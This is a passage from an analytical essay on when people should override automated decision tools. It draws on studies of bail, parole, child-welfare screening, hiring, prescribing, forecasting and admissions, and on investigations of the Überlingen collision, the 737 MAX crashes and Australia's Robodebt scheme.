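Parole officers face a similar choice when they decide how closely to supervise people leaving prison. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied officers in Georgia, where an algorithm uses a score from 1 to 10 to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision. They looked at 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. Officers assigned 1,254 of them to a stricter level than the algorithm recommended and 941 to a more lenient one.

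Stricter overrides were associated with a rate of new arrests 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower over three years, depending on which factors the researchers adjusted for. Lenient overrides made no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell see this as evidence that officers use their discretion well, reducing arrests in one group and saving resources in the other.

That conclusion goes too far. The researchers describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main analysis compares people who got an override with people who didn't, and officers did not choose whom to override at random. They argue that the true benefit must be even larger because officers gave stricter supervision to riskier people. Yet the people with stricter overrides were on average slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime, which would normally suggest a lower chance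 of another arrest. They also had more convictions for violence, so officers may have been worried, reasonably, about how serious a new crime would be. If so, this group might have had fewer arrests even without stricter supervision.

Even if stricter supervision did reduce arrests, this wouldn't show that officers knew who needed it. If it helps everyone equally, choosing people at random would work just as well. A fair test would compare the officers' choices with those of an algorithm that gives extra supervision to the same number of people, just as Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed.

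Closer supervision may not reduce crime in general, however. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) studied a reform that made supervision cheaper and found no evidence that parolees committed more crimes. If closer supervision doesn't generally reduce crime in Georgia either, then either the officers found the few people who benefit from it, or the people they chose were already less likely to be arrested. The Georgia data are consistent with both explanations. Another study of correctional overrides, *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction*, reached the less favourable conclusion that overrides did not improve prediction.

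### When judges have other aims

All these comparisons score judges on predicting misconduct, but a judge may have good reasons to care about other things. Suppose one defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and another has a 15% chance. The first looks after three children and would lose her job if jailed, while the second has no dependants. If the judge can release only one of them, releasing the first makes a missed court date more likely but may do less harm overall. A study that measures only misconduct would count the judge's choice to release her as a mistake.

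In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. A judge who releases someone out of sympathy for their children is therefore pursuing an aim that the law doesn't give her, even if many people would think it a good one. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who criticises such algorithms, objects more broadly in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that whom to jail before trial is a philosophical and political question. That is a good reason not to treat the algorithm's cut-off as a neutral fact, and perhaps to object to the law itself. But once a legislature has chosen an aim, it is fair to ask how well judges pursue it.

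Angelova and colleagues also tested whether other aims could explain the judges' results. To allow for judges caring more about violence than about missed court dates, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but judges did not appear to accept more misconduct to reduce disparities, because those who did better on fairness also tended to do better on accuracy. In separate analyses by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

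These tests can't rule out every aim a judge might have, such as giving weight to a defendant's children or job. But it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would make a judge stricter for a few shifts because of a stranger's arrest, or much stricter towards non-white defendants than white ones.

The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where judges must also balance retribution and mercy, as Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) point out in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. Albright cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's sentencing study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, as evidence that people may respond to an algorithm differently depending on the age of the person they are judging.

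A judge who departs from a risk score may not be making a mistake. The score may rate a 19-year-old as more likely to reoffend because of his youth, while the judge may think his youth makes him less to blame. If she gives him a shorter sentence than the score suggests, she may still agree entirely with its prediction. Counting his later arrests would show the consequences of her leniency, but not whether it was wrong. A rule that made her follow the score would in effect treat youth only as a sign of danger, and a study of predictive accuracy can't show that this is the right way to sentence young people.

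## Overrides on record in child protection, hiring, prescribing and business

Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges lose accuracy when they override a risk score, but people in some other jobs seem to override well. The difference might be explained by what the person knows that the model doesn't, how soon they find out whether they were right, and what they stand to gain or lose. Official records give only a partial view of overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and found that officers sometimes change a risk score through the facts they enter, which can leave no trace of an override.

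### Call workers and a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to screen in each report, which means sending someone to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. An algorithm calculates the score from county records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval to screen one out.

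For about the first year and a half, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros instead of real values, so a parent with a criminal record could look like a parent without one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data, which let them compare the score each worker saw with the score the worker should have seen. Researchers could not have run this test on purpose, because deliberately showing workers false scores about real children would have been unethical.

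Among reports with the same displayed score, workers screened in different shares depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the display. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Reports that should have had the mandatory label had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

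Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Some of that 57% may still have needed an investigation, since a family can be in trouble even if its correct score is below 18.

The investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. Among families investigators visited whose displayed scores were 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators may have been swayed by the same family history that had worried the call worker, so this check is not fully independent. It also excludes all the families the workers screened out.

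De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers had the correct records on their own screens throughout. Workers had also heard the call, and many had learned the job before there was a score, so they may never have noticed that the score was wrong. The data would look the same if a worker had read the file, decided that the family needed a visit and ignored the score. But workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After its introduction, they still screened in about 45% of all reports, but the share they screened in among reports that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

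This is the clearest case on record of people correcting a system's errors. It is weaker evidence that people improve on a working model, because the scores they corrected came from a faulty one, which the county has since fixed.

### Racial gaps in the same county

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used the corrected scores to estimate what would have happened if the county had screened in every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else.

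| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |

A cut-off of 15 produced nearly the largest gap of any cut-off tested, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 upwards. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with updated data that the county supplied later, and the main result held.

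Interviews suggest how this happened. Workers said they looked at the whole report and allowed for what the tool couldn't take into account. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Discounting old records lowers the estimated risk most for families with long records, whatever their race. The workers do not seem to have been aiming for racial balance, since they also screened in many Black children whom the tool would have screened out.

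A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. If those outcomes measure danger to children well, the workers narrowed the gap but made somewhat less accurate decisions. But one of those outcomes is placement in foster care, which depends partly on the child-welfare system's own decisions. If that system is quicker to remove Black children, a tool can predict removals accurately and still overstate the danger to those children. The workers also told the researchers that they were trying to judge something other than these outcomes, so a score based on removals and repeat reports may be the wrong test of their overrides.

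### A field experiment in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate, usually about 30% of those reported. During the trial, the teams could see a risk score only for randomly selected households. The score depended mainly on the family's history with child welfare services and did not reflect the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

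Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries, a difference that fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that drop narrowly reached significance.

Teams didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often than before, and a child's score had almost no relation to the chance of an investigation with or without the tool. Yet teams that saw the score chose better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't, and the children whom teams left alone came to less harm. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together the family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. In their meeting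 notes, teams with the score wrote slightly more about custody, siblings, and what was new or old in the report, which fits this account.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children investigated by a team but not selected by the algorithm would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm. For children the algorithm would have selected but the team didn't investigate, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. With realistic benefits, the teams using the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

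According to their abstract, people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". It is safer to conclude that the teams did about as well as the algorithm would have done under assumptions that favoured it. That is still better than most reviewers do. But the teams did well partly because the algorithm had no information about the allegation, and a model that also used the hotline worker's notes would be harder to beat.

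The trial also examined a hypothetical partial limit on discretion, under which the county would have had to investigate every child who scored 20. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had. The rule would have caught many vulnerable children whose teams hadn't seen the score, and far fewer whose teams had.

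*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps did not widen. Unlike the Colorado teams, the supervisors moved towards the score, but children seem to have benefited in both places. Because the evaluation compared supervisors with and without a score, it doesn't show whether they were right when they departed from it.

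In all these counties, staff learn about a family when an investigator visits, but they usually learn nothing about a family they leave alone unless another report comes in. They have a reason to send an investigator, since nobody wants to have dismissed the report that came before a child's death, and a reason not to, since there are too few investigators to visit everyone. The Colorado workers faced no penalty for ignoring the score, while supervisors in Allegheny had to document their reasons for screening out a mandatory case.

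### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Employers can measure more than child-welfare agencies can, because they know how long each new employee stays. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone.

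Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, which matters in a job where half of all workers leave within 99 days and the first weeks are paid training. Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who overruled the test more often got better or worse results. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a higher-rated applicant who went unhired, and divided the total by the maximum number of exceptions possible.

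Suppose that five green and three yellow applicants want two jobs, and a manager hires one of each colour. She has put a yellow applicant ahead of four unhired greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum would have been ten, if she had hired two yellows ahead of all five greens, so her exception rate is 40%. The average in the study was 22%.

Managers with exception rates about ten percentage points higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

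This comparison is weakened by the fact that Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants. They also compared applicants whom managers had passed over one month and hired later with those hired first. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over green applicants and the yellow applicants hired first was only 4% and could be due to chance.

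For the roughly one quarter of hires with data on output per hour, exceptions did not noticeably raise it, so managers don't seem to have been giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. The researchers can't rule out other benefits, but the work was simple and solitary, which left few other ways for one hire to be better than another.

The managers' private information came mostly from interviews and CVs. They rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn whether their hunches were right. Their incentives were also mixed. A manager at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always had targets for filling jobs, such as 20 people ready to start on 1 March, and often had targets for keeping new hires through training or the first 90 days. Recruiters who were short of a hiring target near the deadline had a reason to take whoever was available.

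This is evidence against hiring a red or yellow applicant over a green one, but it doesn't show that the firms should have hired by the test alone. Nearly half of all applicants were green, so even a manager who made no exceptions still had many applicants to choose from, and the evidence doesn't count against interviewing them.

### Doctors who depart from guidelines

A medical guideline is often a simple algorithm that a doctor applies by hand. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form and can lead to a stroke. Blood thinners lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. Under the guidelines, doctors should therefore add up points for risk factors such as age, diabetes and an earlier stroke, and prescribe when the total is high enough.

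Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, combined American patients' records with data from randomised trials of blood thinners. They found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit from the drugs did not justify doctors' departures from the prescribing guideline. They estimated that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes, a much larger gain than from making more doctors aware of the guideline.

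A doctor may know things that the trial data don't measure, such as that a patient keeps falling over, drinks heavily or refuses to take another pill. But such facts would have to be very common to account for so many departures. Uneven feedback may also play a part. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner may see the patient return with a serious bleed and feel responsible, but she can't tell which patients the drug saved from a stroke. That gives her a reason to prescribe too little even if she cares only about the patient's interests.

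In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to study how often patients followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often than similar patients, even though their own health was at stake.

Neither ignorance of the guidelines nor indifference to the patient can explain this. Doctors may know which recommendations rest on weak evidence or don't suit their own bodies. They may also be too confident that they are exceptions. The study measured what people took, not their health outcomes, so it is compatible with both explanations. The Swedish result also covers many kinds of drug, so the doctors could have been right to ignore some guidelines even if American doctors were wrong to ignore the one on strokes.

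### Sales forecasts and stock

Demand forecasting offers a cleaner test, because companies keep the computer's forecast, the person's revised forecast and the actual sales. There is little or no selective labels problem. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average.

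Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

The size of a change is probably a rough sign of how much private information is behind it. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a reason she could name, such as a promotion next month, while one who raises it from 100 to 104 may only feel that it looks a little low. The difference between upward and downward changes points to bias, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. Incentives may also contribute. A planner who works alongside a sales team probably finds it easier to raise a forecast than to cut one, and empty shelves cause more complaints than excess stock.

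Planners find out actual sales within weeks or months, faster than people get feedback in any other case here, but that evidently didn't stop the small adjustments. A planner can learn whether her override helped only if somebody compares actual sales with both her forecast and the computer's original one. If she changes a forecast from 100 to 104 and the company sells 97, she may remember only that sales were slightly disappointing.

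*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule a tool's decisions about stock. The experiment varied the merchants' power to override, which is rare and allows a direct comparison with the model alone. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by almost 6%.

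But the effect depended on the product. Overrides raised profits for parts in the growth stage, which had little sales history for the tool to learn from. The losses came from older parts, for which the tool had plenty of data. Merchants follow the market and may know that a newer car is about to need its first repairs. They get sales figures for the parts they stock but not for those they leave out, and they may well care more about an annoyed customer than about an unsold part.

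### Admissions officers who barely respond to a score

Most of these studies judge overrides by some outcome. University admissions have no agreed outcome, because officers want a class that meets several aims at once. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether the score changes the decision at all.

The researchers built two models that predicted admission at a selective American university about equally well but were trained on different data. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. The university accepted the experiment because neither model was known to be worse.

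When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Larger disagreements did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that seeing one score rather than the other had little effect on the officers' decisions.

The conclusion is a bit strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of 0.42 percentage points is roughly a tenth of their chances, and the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one point, or a quarter of their chances, which might matter to an applicant. Still, officers clearly weren't deferring to the score. Admission rates rose steeply with it, but apparently because it reflected much the same qualities that officers valued.

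Officers had recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the models lacked, and they knew what the university wanted that year. They wait years to learn how the students they admit turn out, and they never find out about most of those they reject. The experiment can't show whether officers were right to give the score so little weight, but it suggests that experienced staff can treat a score as background when their employer presents it that way, as this university did.

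### Why the results differ

| Who overrides | What they knew that the model didn't | When outcomes came back | Incentive | Result of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call, and correct records during the fault | After a visit; rarely for other families | Avoid missing a child in danger, with few investigators | Corrected many faulty scores |
| Colorado teams | The new allegation | As in Allegheny | As in Allegheny, with no penalty for ignoring the score | Roughly level with the algorithm alone, or better |
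| Hiring managers | Impressions from interviews and CVs | After months, if at all | Fill jobs on time, and often keep people briefly | Hires who left sooner |
| American doctors | The patient's habits and wishes | Bleeds are visible, prevented strokes aren't | Avoid causing harm | Probably more strokes |
| Swedish doctors and relatives | Their own bodies and histories | Slowly, and often never | Their own health | Unknown |
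| Sales planners | Promotions and customers' plans | Within weeks or months | Probably favours optimism | Large changes helped, small ones often hurt |
| Car-parts merchants | The market for newer parts | For stocked parts only | Sales, and perhaps avoiding complaints | Lower profits, except on newer parts |
| Admissions officers | Letters and the university's aims | After years, or never | Build a balanced class | No agreed way to score them |

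Differences in information best explain why some overrides worked and others didn't. People did well when they had a specific, recent fact that the model lacked, such as an allegation or a promotion, and badly when they had only an impression. But it is easy to call information useful once we know that the overrides worked. Before seeing the results, a reasonable person might have guessed that meeting an applicant would help a hiring manager as much as hearing a call helps a call worker.

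The car-parts experiment avoids this circularity, because anyone can see how new a part is before a merchant overrides the tool. The same merchants, with much the same incentives, helped where the tool had little data and did harm where it had a lot. The sales forecasts show a similar contrast between large and small adjustments, though the size of an adjustment is only indirect evidence of what the planner knew.

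Feedback explains these results less well. Planners had the fastest feedback and kept making small, harmful changes, while child-protection workers had some of the slowest and did comparatively well. This is perhaps because Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about intuition, and the child-protection workers may not have needed much of it. Reading in a file that a child has been in foster care before, when the score counts no earlier placements, takes diligence more than trained instinct. Hiring managers, by contrast, were trying to predict from an interview whether a stranger would still be in the job after three months, and people can't develop that skill without finding out how their predictions turned out.

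Incentives seem to affect the direction of people's errors more than their frequency. They may explain why planners adjust upwards, why recruiters settle for a yellow applicant and why judges detain too many people. The Swedish doctors are harder to explain this way. As patients, they had about as strong an incentive as anyone to get their prescriptions right, yet they departed from guidelines more than other patients did. If those departures were mostly mistakes, giving people a personal stake in the outcome won't prevent bad overrides.

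The difference between the call workers and the bail judges is the hardest to explain. Both groups decide quickly, rarely learn what would have happened otherwise, and can expect blame if they are lenient and something goes wrong. Call workers do have better private information, since they hear a fresh account of what is happening in a home, while the judges mostly work from a written report. But part of the difference comes from what each group was compared with. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm that released the same share of people. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared call workers with a malfunctioning one, and Cheng and colleagues found that the repaired tool did better than the call workers on the outcomes it was built to predict. If the call workers were scored the way the judges were, their results might look much more like the judges', and many judges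 could probably improve on an algorithm that was missing a defendant's criminal record.

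## Accidents and failures of automated systems

Most of the evidence so far is averages over many cases, which reveal little about the rare disasters that an override might prevent or cause. The main evidence about those disasters comes from official investigations of single failures, which help show what people could see, how much time they had, and whether the fault affected one case or all of them.

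### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying 69 people and a cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a working collision-warning system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and gives the crew an advisory to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

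The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, found that a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, they received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. A copilot with no assigned duties on the Russian flight pointed out the advisory to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The cargo crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing everyone aboard.

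The Russian crew could see the other aircraft and its symbol on their display, but not the advisory its pilots had received. The controller knew of neither advisory, because TCAS didn't send them to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations, with a visual conflict alert out of service and a faulty telephone system. He told the Russian crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Neither he nor the captain had private information that justified overriding TCAS.

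If the cargo plane had stayed level, the Russian crew would have passed below it, since they had already descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Their override was disastrous because it made the other crew's correct response dangerous. This is a reason to restrict overrides of systems that coordinate in this way, even by people with good judgement.

It isn't clear that the captain was overconfident. The BFU suggests that he may have had high expectations of controllers, had reservations about TCAS, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. His crew had no simulator training with TCAS. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The controller is more likely to have been overconfident, because he didn't call his resting colleague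 for help and decided too early that the conflict was solved.

### How well pilots follow the collision warning

Two large aircraft had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 in similar circumstances. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper from the United Nations aviation agency, explains how the two events led the agency to strengthen its rules. Under the 2003 text of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard it if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take priority. Another clause preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority".

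Almost twenty years later, many pilots still weren't following advisories properly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. By a strict standard, pilots were following only 38% of them correctly after eight seconds. But a pilot who is climbing when told to descend can't reach the required rate of descent that quickly, even by responding as the designers expect. After allowing for this, they found that 55% of responses were correct, and in another 31% the aircraft moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently.

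The results were worse for advisories to climb or descend, like those issued at Überlingen. At most a third of responses were correct by either method. By the more lenient method, about 40% of responses were too weak and about 5% went the wrong way. So most failures look like slow or hesitant flying and only a small share look like deliberate overrides, though radar data can't show the pilots' reasons.

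SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots don't follow an estimated 11% of collision-avoidance advisories, based on 3,800 voluntary responses from pilots. The most common explanation, given for 45% of these cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Pilots may regard this as information the system lacks, but ICAO warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, especially at night.

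Even a pilot who has identified the right aircraft can create danger by ignoring the advisory. SKYbrary describes a Finnair crew in 2011 who kept another aircraft in sight and continued descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had correctly begun to descend and then had to climb instead. Over Switzerland that year, an experienced crew followed a controller's instruction to descend during an advisory to climb, and passed within 50 feet vertically of another aircraft, though 0.6 nautical miles to the side.

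These failures matter because TCAS can prevent mid-air collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites modelling in which the system reduces the risk by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots respond after five seconds, so slower responses probably reduce the benefit. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed at greater vertical distances when pilots followed advisories correctly, but they had too few dangerous cases to measure the effect on collisions.

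### The 737 MAX crashes

The advisories at Überlingen were right, but on two Boeing 737 MAX flights an automatic system acted on false data and the pilots couldn't overcome it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The system, called MCAS, moved part of the tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened when that sensor gave a false reading. On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. Pilots could reverse each movement with a switch on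 the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later. The crew countered the movements one after another but did not fully counter the last few.

Each of these overrides was correct but cancelled only one command. To stop MCAS, the pilots needed to use a different pair of switches, which cut power to the automatic trim. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, used those switches and landed safely. That crew had an extra pilot aboard, according to *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019). This may have helped, since someone who isn't flying has more attention to spare.

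The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, which they could have used to correct the imbalance. The flight data suggest that the crew turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

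Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement and correct it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, which included a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. On the real flights, pilots had to work out what was wrong while all these alarms were going off. The Lion Air crew were further hampered because MCAS was "undisclosed", according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019).

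Indonesia's investigators also found weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's flying and communication that had already appeared in training, according to extracts published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. A better crew might have saved the aircraft, as the previous crew did, but the power to override was a poor safeguard if it worked only when the crew performed unusually well.

The previous crew's success also didn't protect the next flight, because the crew didn't record the continuous stall warning or their use of the cut-off procedure in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about them. The faulty sensor was in one aircraft, but every MAX with the original software depended on a single sensor in the same way.

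### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Unlike the pilots, the officials responsible had years to notice and correct the fault.

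Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 to get a fortnightly average, compared this with the income they had reported each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt where the figures differed. A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$1,000 a fortnight. She would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight when she claimed.

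This error affected anyone with uneven earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that students were especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student could have seen the mistake at once but might have needed old payslips to prove it, since the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11.

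The Robodebt scheme raised debts largely without case-by-case discretion, and the government failed to act when others exercised that discretion later. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging when people appealed, but the government kept using it on everyone else. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years.

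The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says the main lesson is that there "should have been a human in the loop". He is right if that person could have refused to raise a debt without evidence of fortnightly earnings. A caseworker with orders to accept the average as proof would have approved the same debts. Even with good caseworkers, the fault would have been easier to find by examining the formula once than by reviewing hundreds of thousands of its results. The inquiry recommended making such rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

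### Power to stop the system

When every case shares a fault, correcting cases one at a time does not remove the source of the errors. Suppose a faulty rule produces 1,000 wrong decisions a week and reviewers correct 30% of them. After 200 weeks, 140,000 wrong decisions remain. Reviewers who corrected 90% would still leave 20,000. If someone suspended the rule after ten weeks, 7,000 would remain even if reviewers corrected only 30%.

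Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also compensated for many faulty scores without ending the software fault, which lasted about a year and a half. To fix such a fault, someone must collect the individual corrections, notice the pattern and have the authority to act on it. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because its switch blocks only one proposed action.

Pilots could stop MCAS on their own aircraft, but only airlines and regulators could stop the whole MAX fleet. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, more than four months after the first. It was still out of service in October 2019, when the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported the Indonesian findings. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have prevented the second, although the case for doing so was less obvious then.

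Stopping a system can also be dangerous. At Überlingen, TCAS was working, and switching it off would only have removed the protection it offered. Pilots can set TCAS to point out nearby traffic without giving advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found this setting on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over two weeks, and they believe most of the crews had selected it by mistake. An institution therefore needs to know when someone has turned a system off, and to have an adequate replacement. When the Ethiopian pilots turned off MCAS, they also lost their electric trim, which they badly needed.

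At least one AI company has built this kind of power into its own operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The crews at Überlingen had about that long between the advisories and the collision, so the system might be too slow for some emergencies. The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody gives the order. Australian officials could have stopped raising debts by averaging years earlier, but nobody with the authority to order it did so.

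### Cases that nobody investigates

Investigators studied these cases because something went badly wrong. When a pilot ignores a false warning and lands safely, or ignores a correct one and gets lucky, there is usually no public report. The earlier Lion Air crew's successful override became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Before the pilot survey, estimates of how often pilots failed to follow collision advisories ranged from 1% to 35%, according to SKYbrary.

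Counting deaths cannot settle how much discretion people should have to override automated systems. The 71 deaths at Überlingen and the 346 in the MAX crashes don't show that too little human control is five times as dangerous as too much. A fair comparison would also include the collisions that TCAS prevented, the times when pilots safely overcame a faulty system, and the harmless mistakes made by both pilots and automated systems.

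Accident reports also rarely isolate the effect of an override. The BFU attributed the collision to the Russian crew's descent, the controller's late instruction, inadequate night staffing and contradictory rules. Removing any one of these might have prevented it. The reports are good evidence of how a disaster can happen, but estimating how often overrides help requires records like the European radar data, which include advisories whether or not anything went wrong. Even those records don't show what would have happened if each pilot had responded differently.

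## What laws and liability rules ask of human reviewers

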